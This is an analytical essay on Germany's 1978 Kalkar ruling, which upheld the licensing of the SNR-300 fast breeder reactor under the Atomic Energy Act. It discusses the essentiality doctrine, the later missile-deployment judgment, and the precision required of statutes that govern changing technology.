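# Germany's Kalkar ruling: parliament's duty to decide on nuclear power and the residual risk citizens must bear

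## What was the Kalkar case, and how did it reach the Constitutional Court?

The Kalkar case was a dispute over the licence for a nuclear power station near Kalkar, a small town on the lower Rhine in West Germany. In 1973 a farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site asked a court to annul the licence. His suit led to a constitutional question about whether parliament itself had decided enough about this kind of reactor or had left too much to the officials who issue licences. The Federal Constitutional Court, the only court that can strike down an act of the federal parliament, ruled on the question on 8 August 1978. Lawyers cite the decision as BVerfGE 49, 89, after the volume and page of the Court's official reports, or as Kalkar I.

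### The reactor

The planned station was a fast breeder. In the light-water reactors of ordinary nuclear power stations, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A fast breeder keeps its neutrons fast, so it is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. Some of the neutrons split plutonium and release heat. Others strike uranium-238, the common form of uranium and a poor fuel, and turn it into plutonium. With the right layout, the reactor makes more plutonium than it burns. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium as a by-product, and this became one of the main points of argument in the case.

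The Kalkar plant, called SNR-300 from the German for "fast sodium-cooled reactor", was a prototype designed to produce 300 megawatts of electricity. The Federal Constitutional Court's full judgment, available in Chinese translation as *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), briefly describes the design. The reactor had a central fission zone of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, surrounded by a breeding zone of uranium oxide. Sodium in a closed primary circuit would pass its heat to sodium in a second circuit, which would boil water to drive the turbine.

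Governments wanted breeders because they expected uranium to run short. Schneller Brüter GbR's *Kalkar nuclear power station* (1971), a brochure from the project company, argued that more water-cooled reactors would need more uranium and that the supply was limited. A 1977 paper of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the federal parliament, estimated that without any reprocessing of spent fuel, the uranium it considered would yield energy equal to about 10 billion tonnes of oil, roughly what 200 gigawatts of reactors generate in 30 years. Recycling the plutonium in ordinary reactors would raise that only to 13 billion tonnes. A breeder can use the uranium-238 that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused, so its supporters spoke of an almost unlimited supply.

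Marth (1992), in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, traced the project to a group that the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre set up on 1 April 1960. Marth later led the Karlsruhe breeder project and clearly sympathizes with it. West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands split the financing 70:15:15. The utilities first picked a site at Weisweiler, near Aachen, but too many people lived there. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of expert advisers, recommended a place with fewer than 40,000 inhabitants within five kilometres, and Kalkar qualified. There was little opposition yet. According to Marth, officials from several towns and districts wrote to the research ministry asking for the reactor.

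Licensing changed the reactor's design considerably. The authorities and their experts required the builders to plan for a runaway chain reaction in the core and to install a cooled basin under the reactor to catch and hold molten fuel. Marth considered the basin requirement clearly beyond international practice at the time. The estimated price rose from 310 million marks in 1965 to 670 million in 1971 and about 1.5 billion in November 1972. To save on fuel costs, the planners also replaced part of the breeding zone, which annoyed the Karlsruhe scientists because the breeder would then have made slightly less plutonium than it burned.

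### The licence and the statute behind it

The legal basis for licensing the Kalkar reactor was the Atomic Energy Act of 23 December 1959. Section 7 requires a licence to build, operate or substantially alter a fixed installation for producing, processing or splitting nuclear fuel. It does not list types of reactor or mention fast breeders.

The second paragraph sets out six conditions. The applicant and the people in charge must be reliable and have the necessary expertise. Other staff must know how to run the plant safely, what dangers it may present and which protective measures apply. The applicant must provide for its liability to pay compensation and protect the plant against sabotage and other outside interference. The site must not conflict with overriding public interests, above all clean water, air and soil. Most of the legal argument concerned the remaining condition, number 3.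 In Donald Kommers's English extract from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), it requires "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" against damage from building and operating the plant. The German phrase for "existing scientific knowledge and technology" is usually translated as "state of science and technology".

An applicant who meets all six conditions still has no right to a licence. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, asked for this rule when the Act was being drafted, because nuclear law was new and officials might encounter dangers that the conditions didn't cover. The authorities also license large plants in stages, and the first partial licence settles the site and basic concept before much of the detailed engineering is done.

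Two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia signed the first partial licence for Kalkar on 18 December 1972. The farmer from the village of Hönnepel, whom Marth names as Maas, filed his suit with the Administrative Court in Düsseldorf in February 1973. Building work started in April. The court dismissed the suit on 30 October 1973 because, by Marth's summary, the licence infringed none of the farmer's rights. He appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster.

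Politics had turned against nuclear power by the time the Münster court acted. Construction at Kalkar was running 20 months late in 1976. In April 1977 US President Jimmy Carter announced that he would stop the American breeder prototype at Clinch River and postpone commercial reprocessing indefinitely. On 18 August the Münster court suspended the appeal and sent the case to the Constitutional Court. In September about 35,000 opponents of nuclear power demonstrated at Kalkar.

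### How a lower court can refer a statute

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, took effect in May 1949. Günther, in *El Tribunal Constitucional de la Republica Federal de Alemania*, treats its adoption as the foundation of a new era in German constitutional justice, and Article 100 shows why. Any German judge may examine whether a statute complies with the Basic Law, but a judge who concludes that a federal act does not comply may not simply disregard it. If the outcome of the case depends on the act, the judge must suspend the proceedings and ask the Constitutional Court for a ruling. The Constitutional Court decides only whether the statute is valid, and the original court then decides the case in line with that ruling.

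The Constitutional Court therefore had to decide whether section 7 was compatible with the Basic Law in so far as it allowed the licensing of fast breeders. It did not have to decide whether the SNR-300 was safe or whether the ministers had been right to license it.

The Münster judges thought it did not. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an English abstract of their decision, they relied on the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, all from Article 20 of the Basic Law. They started from the essentiality doctrine, which requires parliament to make the essential decisions itself. They thought parliament had made the basic choice to use nuclear energy but had worded section 7 so loosely that the executive could introduce fast breeders on its own.

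### What each side told the Court

The Münster court worried that each step would force the next. A breeder's first load requires plutonium from ordinary reactors, so the country must reprocess spent fuel and keep a stock of plutonium, giving up the option of burying the spent fuel as it is. Later, the breeder's own spent fuel must also be dealt with. If a political or economic crisis then stops reprocessing, the country must store large amounts of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,390 years, and pass down the knowledge of how to guard it for generations. If reprocessing continues, large amounts of dangerous material must be transported. The judges called these constraints irreversible. They also feared that guarding so much plutonium would push the state towards a degree of surveillance that a free constitution could not tolerate. The Act contained controls on storage, transport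 and waste, but the judges believed that once breeders were in use, these would only let officials react to a development that parliament could no longer steer. They conceded that they could not yet say whether their assessment was right.

The farmer also argued that the country was heading for a "plutonium economy", with 120 breeders by 2025 and about 300 tonnes of new fuel elements transported every year. The first load for Kalkar alone would contain around 850 kilograms of fissile plutonium. By his estimate, five kilograms were enough for a bomb with the force of the one dropped on Nagasaki, so the load would be enough for 170 bombs. He warned that security checks would start with the workers and spread to their relatives and acquaintances, and that a single case of nuclear blackmail could give the police a reason to suspend political freedoms.

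He also described a possible accident at the SNR-300 in which inhaled plutonium alone would cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer, more than 10,000 of bone cancer and over 1,000 of genetic damage, and large areas would be uninhabitable for a long time. The judgment contains no finding on these figures, so they remain one party's claim, but his legal argument did not depend on their being exact. Condition number 3 left open whether the necessary precautions should be based on the likelihood of an accident or its severity. He argued that officials were therefore deciding how far to protect the life and health of the whole population, which was parliament's decision to make. He added that, according to the available forecasts, the country could meet its electricity demand in the coming years without breeders.

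The interior minister replied for the federal government that parliament had known exactly what it was doing. The official explanation of the bill in the 1950s had expressly mentioned reactors that produce plutonium-239. Parliament had amended the Act four times since 1959 without excluding breeders, had debated nuclear energy repeatedly, and had spent nearly 3 billion marks on breeder development. The light-water reactors already running or under construction in West Germany would produce about 3,600 kilograms of fissile plutonium a year, about as much as the 3,000 to 4,000 kilograms in the entire fuel cycle of the SNR-300. The minister thought it practically impossible for terrorists to build a bomb from such material and saw no need for a "totalitarian police state" to guard it.

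These numbers do not really contradict the farmer's, because he was objecting to a future fleet of breeders and the government was describing a single prototype. They disagreed about whether building the prototype would commit the country to the fleet. The government and the operating company maintained that it would not, because Kalkar would provide experience and a decision on commercial breeders would come much later. The project's history gives the farmer some support. Wirtz (1972), who headed the Karlsruhe institute where the German work began, wrote in *Fast Reactor Development in Germany* that this work had aimed at an economical commercial power plant from the beginning. The government evidently saw the difficulty too. It told the Bundestag that, after cabinet decisions in November and December 1977, it was examining an amendment that would list the permitted reactor types and restrict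 breeders to demonstration and prototype plants. The cabinet was responding to the legal uncertainty that the Münster referral had created.

North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministers had issued the licence, disputed the referral's reasoning. It argued that the same six conditions applied to every reactor, so they could not be precise enough for a light-water reactor but too vague for a breeder. If the real complaint was that parliament had thought too little about plutonium, the state argued, that was a political criticism, and tighter drafting would not remove the danger. I think this is the strongest reply in the file, though it answers only the charge of vagueness.

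 It leaves untouched the claim that parliament had to decide on breeders separately, whatever the wording of the conditions.

The operating company, which had joined the proceedings, relied on an opinion by the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl. He argued that the Münster judges had challenged the wrong provision, because section 7 deals with fixed plants, while other sections of the Act cover the transport of plutonium and the disposal of waste. The company also said that a conventional 1,300-megawatt nuclear station makes about 220 kilograms of plutonium a year, while a breeder of the same size makes at most 200. According to the company, the partners had put some 1.2 billion marks into the SNR-300 and needed another 1.7 billion to finish it by the end of 1983. It said that abandoning the project would cost Germany up to 2 billion marks extra, and that every month of delay would cost between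 10 and 15 million.

The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes between citizens and public authorities, would have heard any further appeal, and it took the most detached view. Its Seventh Senate admitted that it did not yet know enough about breeder technology to judge the constitutional questions reliably, but it had doubts about the referral. If Kalkar was only a prototype, the fears about a plutonium economy might have no bearing on the farmer's case. If the dangers proved real and unpreventable, the applicant could not show the precautions that condition number 3 demands, and the authorities would have to refuse the licence. On that reading, section 7 would remain valid because it already prevented the authorities from licensing a dangerous breeder.

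The Constitutional Court unanimously held that section 7, paragraphs 1 and 2, is compatible with the Basic Law insofar as it allows the authorities to license fast breeders.

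## Which decisions about a dangerous technology must parliament take itself?

The Constitutional Court upheld section 7 because it found that parliament had itself made the decisions about nuclear power that only parliament may make. The judges used the essentiality doctrine to separate those decisions from the ones a government may make alone. The doctrine was then only a few years old and had developed mostly in disputes about schools.

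### From intrusions to essential decisions

In the German monarchies of the nineteenth century, the king's officials needed a statute, and so the consent of an elected chamber, only when they intruded on a citizen's liberty or property. Lawyers call this rule the reservation of statute. Under it, the police need a statute to lock someone up, but a ministry can open a museum without one. The rule is not explicit in the Basic Law, but in the Kalkar ruling the Federal Constitutional Court derived it from Article 20(3), which binds officials and judges to the law.

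The old rule had a large gap, because lawyers treated prisoners, soldiers and schoolchildren as part of the state's own organisation, in a "special relationship of power" where the administration could largely make its own rules. In the early 1970s education ministries still commonly carried out whole school reforms by regulation. The Constitutional Court abandoned this doctrine in 1972, in a case about prisoners. *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes what followed in schools. A court in Hesse declared the state's 1972 reform of the upper secondary classes unlawful, because the way a school is organised affects pupils' career prospects too much to be decided by regulation alone. The Constitutional Court also classed the subject of that reform as essential, along with sex education.

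Sex education affects the right of parents to bring up their children, and the upper classes of a school help decide who can enter which profession. But "intrusion" describes both reforms poorly, because neither locked anyone up or took anything away. In August 1978 the Court described the wider rule as settled case law, citing six of its own rulings, most of them about schools. It held that the legislature must take all essential decisions itself in fundamental areas of regulation, above all where people exercise fundamental rights, and that it no longer matters whether the state "intrudes" in the old sense.

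The reason for the rule had changed too. Under a monarchy, the reservation of statute protected citizens from a government they had not chosen. Under the Basic Law, the chancellor depends on a majority in the Bundestag, so that reason has lost some of its force, and the Court pointed to a democratic one instead. Parliament is the only federal body that the people elect directly, and it debates in public. The doctrine therefore restrains parliament as well as the government, because a majority can't avoid voting on an awkward question by leaving it to a minister.

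### The test and the quarrel over political controversy

A court applying the doctrine must decide whether the matter needs a statute at all and, if parliament has passed one, whether parliament settled enough of the matter in it. The second question arose in a 1981 case about one state's school law, which authorised the ministry to regulate the expulsion of pupils but set none of the conditions. The Constitutional Court found that this left too much to the ministry, because expulsion can shut a child out of a whole type of school. The Court did let the ministry set the conditions for making a pupil repeat a year, which is a much milder measure. It added that cases of this kind vary so much that regulating them all would overwhelm a parliament.

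In the Kalkar ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court used the same criteria for both parts of the test. A judge must consider the regulation's subject and intensity, and evaluate them by the main principles of the Basic Law, especially the fundamental rights.

The Münster court had proposed something closer to a sliding scale, based on four factors: how far the fundamental rights of the people affected need protection, how much the rule matters to the general public, how politically controversial it is, and how intense the state's action is. The higher a matter scores on these factors, the more specific parliament's own decision has to be. Breeder reactors scored high on all four, so the court concluded that section 7 should have contained a more concrete plan.

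Most of this scale reappears in the Constitutional Court's reasoning. When the Court explained why nuclear power is an essential matter, it referred to citizens' freedom and equality, general living conditions, and the kind and intensity of the regulation, which roughly cover three of the Münster factors. It left out political controversy, holding that a political dispute over a question cannot change the powers the constitution has assigned.

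There are good reasons not to count controversy when deciding which questions parliament must settle itself. If it counted, a protest movement or an opposition party could move a decision from the government to parliament just by fighting over it, and the decision might move back once the dispute died down. A rule that gravely affects a small and unpopular group might cause no dispute at all. But parliament offers open debate between elected parties, which a ministry doesn't, and a bitterly disputed question probably needs that debate most.

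German lawyers still disagree about this. The Court confirmed its position in 1998 in a case about the reform of German spelling, which had caused years of public argument. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages name three legal writers who take the opposite view, including Roman Herzog and Andreas Voßkuhle, both former presidents of the Constitutional Court.

### Why parliament does not decide everything

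Before it turned to nuclear power, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the essentiality doctrine doesn't require parliament to take every important political decision. It began with how the Basic Law divides decisions among state bodies. Under Article 65, the chancellor sets the guidelines of policy. The Bundestag doesn't decide on its own dissolution under Article 68 or on a legislative emergency under Article 81. The government establishes and breaks off relations with foreign states. A Bundestag that objects to such a decision can use its budget powers or bring down the government by electing a new chancellor, but it can't take the decision itself under the Basic Law.

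The Court then rejected the argument that only members of parliament have a mandate from the people. Article 20(2) says that all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. The framers of the Basic Law therefore gave the executive a standing of its own. Its members also have a personal, though indirect, mandate, because voters elect the Bundestag, which elects the chancellor, who selects the ministers. In the Court's view, concluding from the idea of democracy that parliament must take every decision would replace the constitution's balance with a "monism" of power.

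The first headnote of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling states that no one may deduce from parliamentary democracy that parliament has priority over the other branches and use that priority as a principle of interpretation to override the specific powers the constitution assigns. The reasoning repeats this almost word for word. Donald Kommers's widely available English extract mistakenly says the court is "able to deduce" this priority.

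The argument goes a little further than it needed to in answering the Münster court, which had accepted that parliament should confine itself to essential decisions and hadn't asked for every decision to be reserved for parliament. But it still weakens one way of making that court's case. After Kalkar, nobody can argue that a decision belongs to parliament merely because it is momentous and parliament is the most democratic body. The claim must rest on something more specific, such as the decision's effect on fundamental rights or a particular article of the Basic Law.

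### Nuclear power and the breeder

The doctrine applied in full to nuclear power because setting the rules for it is legislation, which is parliament's own field. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the choice for or against the peaceful use of nuclear energy is a "fundamental and essential decision" that only the legislature may make. Lawyers call this the fundamental decision on a technology, as distinct from decisions on single plants. The Court relied on nuclear power's effects on citizens' lives and rights, and on the regulation it unavoidably requires. A parliament that chooses reactors also commits the country to licensing operators, controlling transports, limiting radiation and guarding waste, often for a very long time.

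The same reasoning covered the rules for licensing individual plants. Refusing a licence restricts how a company can use its property, so even the nineteenth-century rule would have required a statute for the refusal. The Court added that licensing decisions also affect other people. This mattered for someone like the farmer at Hönnepel, because a private company owned the reactor that worried him and the state had only given permission. On the old view, it was hard to say that the state had intruded on his rights.

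The Federal Constitutional Court found that section 7 covers breeders, although the section doesn't mention them. Section 2 of the Act counts plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel. The official explanation of the bill includes reactors that produce it among the installations covered by section 7. The judges took this to mean breeders above all, since light-water reactors make plutonium only as a by-product. They also noted that the importance of breeders for future reactor development was already common knowledge in 1959.

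This reading of the Act is convincing, and nobody in the proceedings disputed it. Even the Münster judges agreed that section 7 covered breeders. They doubted that parliament had ever considered what breeders would lead to, and the evidence that it had is much weaker. The explanation accompanying the government's bill shows that the drafters had breeders in mind and that members of parliament could have known this, but not that anyone in the chamber thought about reprocessing or about stocks of plutonium that later generations would have to guard.

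The Court replied that the constitution doesn't require parliament to show in the statute which consequences it has considered, or to declare there that it accepts them. Parliament bears political responsibility for all the consequences of its decision, whether or not it has listed them. The judges compared the Act with the law on road traffic, which nobody would call unconstitutional just because it doesn't say that parliament accepts the dangers of driving.

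The comparison with road traffic is a good argument against requiring a declaration. A sentence in the Act accepting "all consequences" would have protected no one, and parliament could have added it without considering what those consequences were. The comparison is a weaker answer to the underlying worry that parliament may not have known what it was accepting. Road deaths happen every day and are counted, so a parliament that leaves traffic law unchanged knows fairly well what it is accepting, but in 1959 no country had any experience of a large breeder programme. The Court would have better addressed the Münster judges' concern if it had required some evidence of deliberation, such as a debate or a committee report on the main consequences. But judges would then have had to assess the quality of parliamentary debates, for which they have no obvious standard.

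According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the ruling clearly means that parliament need not decide on each new type of reactor, because allowing nuclear installations at all is an essential decision but allowing a particular type is not. The Court did hold that parliament need not list the permitted types, so the constitution did not require the list that the government had told the Bundestag it was considering. But the judges also took care to show that the lawmakers of 1959 had included breeders, which makes a narrower reading possible. On that reading, section 7 covers breeders because parliament decided to cover them, and a type of reactor that nobody had in mind in 1959 might need its own decision. The ruling doesn't settle which reading is right, because the case concerned only the breeder.

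The Court also found that parliament had decided enough in the Act itself. Section 1 contains the decision to use nuclear energy and limits it by requiring the greatest possible protection against its dangers. Section 7 sets the conditions for a licence. Parliament left officials to decide, under an open standard, how much risk a licensed plant may still carry. The judges treated this as a separate question of how precise a statute must be.

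### Does "essential" mean anything?

Critics can fairly object that the doctrine is circular, because it requires parliament to decide essential matters and then defines essential matters as those parliament must decide. Unless "essential" has an independent meaning, it is only a label for whatever result the judges prefer.

In 2015, almost four decades after Kalkar, the Bundestag's own research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) called the extent of parliament's duty to decide an unsolved legal problem. It found no unambiguous criteria for what parliament must regulate itself, only considerations that judges weigh against each other. Severe effects on fundamental rights, a large number of people affected, long-lasting effects, large costs and serious consequences for the structure of the state favour a statute. Fast-changing facts, the need for technical standards from outside the law,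 and the limits of parliament's time and expertise weigh against a detailed one.

A defender of the doctrine can answer that one of these considerations, the severity of the effect on fundamental rights, clearly outweighs the others. In the case of the 1998 spelling reform, the Constitutional Court looked at how severely the new spelling affected the rights of parents and pupils and concluded that schools could teach it without a special statute. A judge who simply added up the factors would probably have called the reform essential, because it affected practically everyone who writes German and was meant to last for generations. Severity also explains the difference between expulsion and repeating a year. According to the research service, the Court has so far applied the doctrine only to matters that affect fundamental rights, though it has left itself room to go further.

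Vagueness in borderline cases is also less damaging than it sounds. Courts routinely apply terms such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" without an exact definition, and their rulings become more predictable as they decide more cases. After a dozen school cases, an education ministry has a fair idea of when it needs a statute.

There are strong reasons to let parliament decide about a dangerous technology, and strong reasons to leave it to officials. Nuclear power can kill large numbers of people, its waste lasts for millennia and it costs billions, all of which argue for parliament. But the science changes quickly and few members of parliament understand it, which argues for officials. The Court divided the decision, so that parliament chooses whether to have the technology and officials judge how safe each plant must be. This division is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the word "essential".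 The farmer had wanted parliament to decide how far to protect the population's life and health, and he had a strong case because that decision severely affects fundamental rights. He lost because the judges gave more weight to the practical reasons for letting the executive assess risk.

The doctrine is therefore most reliable in extreme cases. Under it, the government cannot introduce nuclear power by decree, and parliament does not have to approve every technical detail. Between these extremes, lawyers who accept the doctrine can reach opposite results, as the judges in Münster and those of the Constitutional Court did over the same section of the Act.

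### The missiles of 1983

Five years after Kalkar, the Green party tried to use the idea of essential decisions against nuclear weapons. In December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe, while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. The West German government gave its final consent in November 1983. The Greens, who had entered the Bundestag that year, asked the Constitutional Court to declare that the government had needed a statute before consenting. They argued that a Pershing-2 missile launched from West Germany could reach Moscow in about 12 to 14 minutes. They said such short warning times encouraged both sides to rely on error-prone computers and made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

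The challengers lost by seven votes to one. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) set out when foreign policy needs a statute. Article 59(2) requires one for certain kinds of treaty, and Article 24(1) requires one when Germany transfers sovereign powers to an international organisation. Germany's consent to the missiles was not a treaty, but it amounted to a transfer of powers because the American president, acting for NATO, would decide whether to fire them from German soil. The majority held that parliament had already authorised this transfer in March 1955, in the statutes approving NATO membership and the presence of foreign troops.

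The judges held that the two articles are exhaustive, so nobody can add a further requirement by calling a decision essential. The Basic Law contains no rule that the legislature must take every "objectively essential" decision. The government may take foreign policy decisions that may be existential for the country, and the constitution accepts the political risks. The majority cited the Kalkar ruling's passages on the government's own democratic mandate and warned against "parliamentary monism". It also rejected the argument that powers should shift to parliament because its more open procedure leads to better decisions. The Bundestag still had its usual means of control, and it had voted on 22 November 1983 to approve the deployment.

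Justice Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz dissented, citing a slightly later passage of Kalkar than the majority had. In his view, Article 59(2) applies the general rule that the legislature must take all essential decisions itself, and the majority should have read it that way. He also found it implausible that parliament in 1955 had indefinitely authorised kinds of weapons that no one could then imagine. The Münster judges had raised much the same objection about breeder reactors. Both times, the Court replied that the earlier parliament had known enough. In 1959 the explanation of the bill had mentioned plutonium-239, and in 1955 members had known that there were nuclear weapons on German territory.

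Under the two rulings, a government needs a statute before it can license a nuclear power station, but it can let an ally station nuclear missiles on the strength of a general statute almost thirty years old. This is odd, because the missiles were at least as dangerous. The cases differ because a reactor licence gives a company rights under German law and affects its neighbours, while the consent to the missiles was an act between states with no direct effect on anyone's legal position at home. A dangerous technology brought in under an alliance can therefore largely fall outside the Kalkar rule for technologies licensed under German law.

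The scope of this exception is less certain than the vote suggests. The Greens had also argued that the missiles endangered the right to life and that existing law took too little account of this. The Federal Constitutional Court declared that argument inadmissible because a parliamentary group in a dispute between constitutional bodies can defend only the Bundestag's own powers. The majority therefore rejected the claim that great political importance alone requires a statute, but did not decide whether danger to citizens' lives might require one. Such danger was a large part of why the decision to allow nuclear power counted as essential in 1978.

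In July 1994 the Court gave parliament a larger role in military matters by ruling that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, to send armed forces into action. The Bundestag consents to each operation by a simple resolution, without passing a law. Georg Nolte (1994) saw the ruling as a move away from the 1984 missile judgment on what counts as a transfer of sovereign powers. The 1994 ruling, however, concerned German troops and not an ally's weapons. When the American and German governments announced in 2024 that they planned to station long-range American weapons in Germany again, the Bundestag's research staff turned first to the 1984 judgment.

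## How precise must the law be when the technology keeps changing?

Parliament can vote on a question and still word its answer so loosely that officials make the real choice. German constitutional law therefore requires statutes to be definite enough for people to work out roughly what they must do, and to limit what officials and judges can decide. The Münster judges thought section 7 was not definite enough. Its condition number 3 requires every precaution necessary under the state of science and technology, but specifies no figure, device or level of safety for a reactor.

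### Why the Court accepted an open standard

The Federal Constitutional Court started from its settled view that a statute may use undefined legal terms. How precise they must be depends on the subject and on how severely the rule restricts people's rights, and the Court had long required less precision where the facts vary greatly or change fast. It readily accepted some of the other conditions in section 7 as precise enough. "Reliability", for example, also appears in the statutes on trades and restaurants, where long practice had given the word a usable meaning.

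Condition number 3 was harder to specify precisely. Even a finished technology usually has too many parts and processes for parliament to write a safety requirement for each. Nuclear technology was far from finished, so parliament would also have had to keep amending its requirements. The judges accepted some uncertainty in the law where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule at all, since either would leave fundamental rights less protected. They expected ordinances, administrative practice and judgments to reduce this uncertainty over time.

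The judges also found more guidance in the Act than the farmer had. They read it as requiring the chance of harm to be as small as possible, and the graver the potential harm, the smaller that chance must be. Officials therefore know to reduce the risk but not when they have reduced it enough, so the Court also needed an account of residual risk.

### Three ways to refer to technical knowledge

A legislature that doesn't want to write technical rules can refer to knowledge outside the statute. The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three formulas for doing this in German law, each harder for officials and judges to apply than the one before.

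The mildest standard is "generally recognised rules of technology". The Machine Protection Act of 24 June 1968 used it to determine which machines a manufacturer could sell. An official or judge applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think, so in effect the practitioners decide. Marburger explained in his 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that the formula refers to methods proven in practice. A new safeguard doesn't count until the trade has adopted it, so the law always lags behind the technology.

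The Federal Immission Control Act, which deals with air pollution and noise, refers to the "state of technology". Under this standard, a safeguard can count before it has general recognition; according to Marburger, it is enough that trials make its practical suitability appear assured. The standard adapts faster to new technology, but officials can no longer settle a question by finding the majority view. They have to examine the engineers' disagreements and judge for themselves what is technically necessary, suitable and avoidable.

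The Atomic Energy Act sets the strictest standard, the "state of science and technology". Officials must require the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, and they must take a position on the science when experts disagree. The Court left open how closely judges must check the officials' conclusions.

Under this last formula, the authority must refuse the licence if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot yet provide. The Federal Administrative Court had said so in 1972, in a case about the nuclear power station at Würgassen, and the Constitutional Court adopted its reading. At Kalkar the builders could supply the basin for molten fuel, at a price. If science had shown that the basin was necessary and nobody had been able to build one that would hold, the ministers could not have settled for the best available substitute. Donald Kommers's English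 extract omits the Constitutional Court's passage on this rule, which makes the formula look milder than it is.

How strict the formula is in practice depends on what counts as science. Marburger thought an outsider's findings count in principle as much as the prevailing view, but only if experiments have tested them. Otherwise, he argued, the formula meant to be the safest would admit the most errors and might allow more risk than the milder ones. He is right about untested claims that a safeguard works, but his argument is less convincing for untested warnings. An authority that acts on a mistaken warning wastes money, while one that ignores a correct warning may license a dangerous plant.

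Other lawyers found the formula too strict. The law professor Rudolf Lukes objected that the courts were reducing "science and technology" to science alone. Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court but not one of the Kalkar judges, discussed the complaint in a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981), by Benda, Joschek and colleagues. He agreed that human knowledge by itself sets no limit on safety demands, because someone can always think of another, even one that nobody could pay for or build.

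### Dynamic protection of fundamental rights

After showing that an open standard was tolerable, the Court argued that such a standard also protects people better than a precise one would.

The Act aims at the best possible protection of life, health and property against nuclear dangers. Whether a plant achieves this depends on many factors that affect one another, such as the site, the strength of the structures, the materials, the way the process copes with faults and the behaviour of the staff. For example, the failure of one safety system matters less if the plant has several independent ones. New research changes both the factors and their relative weight. If parliament had fixed a limit in 1959, an operator could have gone on relying on it long after scientists knew better. In the English version of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, such rigid rules would be "regression at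 the expense of safety". Open wording lets the executive adapt its requirements faster than parliament could amend the Act, so protection rises as knowledge grows. The judges called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

The Court could treat vagueness in the law as a protection of rights, although lawyers usually see it as a threat because it leaves citizens dependent on officials' discretion. Here the reactor's operator and its neighbours have opposite interests. The operator bears most of the uncertainty, while the neighbours benefit from a standard that can become stricter.

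Such a rule did create uncertainty. Rüdiger Nolte (1984) pointed out in *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen* that its content changes automatically with scientific progress, so officials have to work it out afresh each time, usually in fields where they lack expertise. As far as he could see, no German nuclear power station had started up in the preceding years without first going through court proceedings.

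The Court's argument is strong against a statute with only rigid rules. But parliament could also have set a minimum and required officials to go beyond it as knowledge advanced. That minimum would also become outdated, but this would do little harm as long as officials had to demand more. The judges said that parliament could set relatively stable values, such as upper limits for certain kinds of radiation, but held that it didn't have to. Parliament has since set such limits. According to the federal environment ministry's manual *Handbuch über die Zusammenarbeit zwischen Bund und Ländern im Atomrecht* (2025), the Radiation Protection Act of 2017 was the first formal act to regulate radiation protection, including its limits.

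Marburger went further and wanted parliament to set numerical limits on risk by statute, and review them regularly, if risk analysis ever became reliable enough. He thought the methods of 1981 were not ready. He also saw that an open standard can only follow scientific research, so it doesn't become stricter if nobody studies a hazard.

Speed can also work against safety, because officials who can tighten a requirement without a vote in parliament can also relax it without one. The Act's aim of the best possible protection restrains them only if somebody notices and objects.

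### The power to refuse

Even an open standard can miss a danger, so officials can refuse an applicant who meets all six conditions. In most fields the Federal Constitutional Court would not have accepted this. Where a statute forbids an activity until an authority approves it, the Court's case law requires the legislature itself to set out the grounds for refusal, and applicants have a right to approval if none of those grounds applies. Otherwise officials could decide as they pleased who may enter a trade or use their own property, both of which are freedoms the Basic Law protects.

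The judges made an exception for nuclear energy because its dangers were new in kind and extent, and parliament could reasonably consider knowledge of them far from sufficient. They found support in the treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, under which special fissile materials belong to the Community and companies have only a right to use them. A nuclear operator therefore starts with a weaker claim than the owner of an ordinary factory. The exception is narrow because parliament had still set the conditions for a licence, and officials may use their discretion only to serve the purposes of the Act, when special and unexpected circumstances call for it. The Court added that reactors can endanger neighbouring countries, and that international cooperation would be harder without this discretion.

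By 1978 novelty was becoming a weaker reason to give officials discretion over ordinary reactors, since Germany's first nuclear power station, at Kahl, had started up in 1961. It was still a strong reason for breeders. Officials can also use that discretion only to refuse a plant that meets the licensing conditions, not to license one that fails them.

### From the statute to the technical rule

A phrase like "necessary precaution" is too vague for engineers to build from. Marburger gave the example of an engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will carry its load. Knowing that the ceiling complies with the recognised rules doesn't help, because the engineer needs to know how thick it is, how the builders mixed the concrete and where they put the steel.

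German authorities bridge this gap with several layers of rules, such as those limiting the radioactive substances that a plant releases in normal operation. At the top, section 7 requires the necessary precaution. Under the Act, the government issued the Radiation Protection Ordinance of 1976, which set a yearly limit of 30 millirem for people exposed to such releases. Benda called this the "30-millirem concept". The ordinance also required operators to keep radiation as low as they could. Below it, the Bundesumweltministerium lists a general administrative regulation on how to determine the dose that a plant's releases cause. Detailed technical standards cover how to monitor radioactivity. Finally, the authority writes the requirements into the licence. Federal guidelines and similar documents bind the operator only at that point.

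An ordinance under the Atomic Energy Act normally needs the consent of the Bundesrat, but not if it only replaces physical, technical or radiobiological values with new ones. The government can therefore change such a value without a vote in either chamber.

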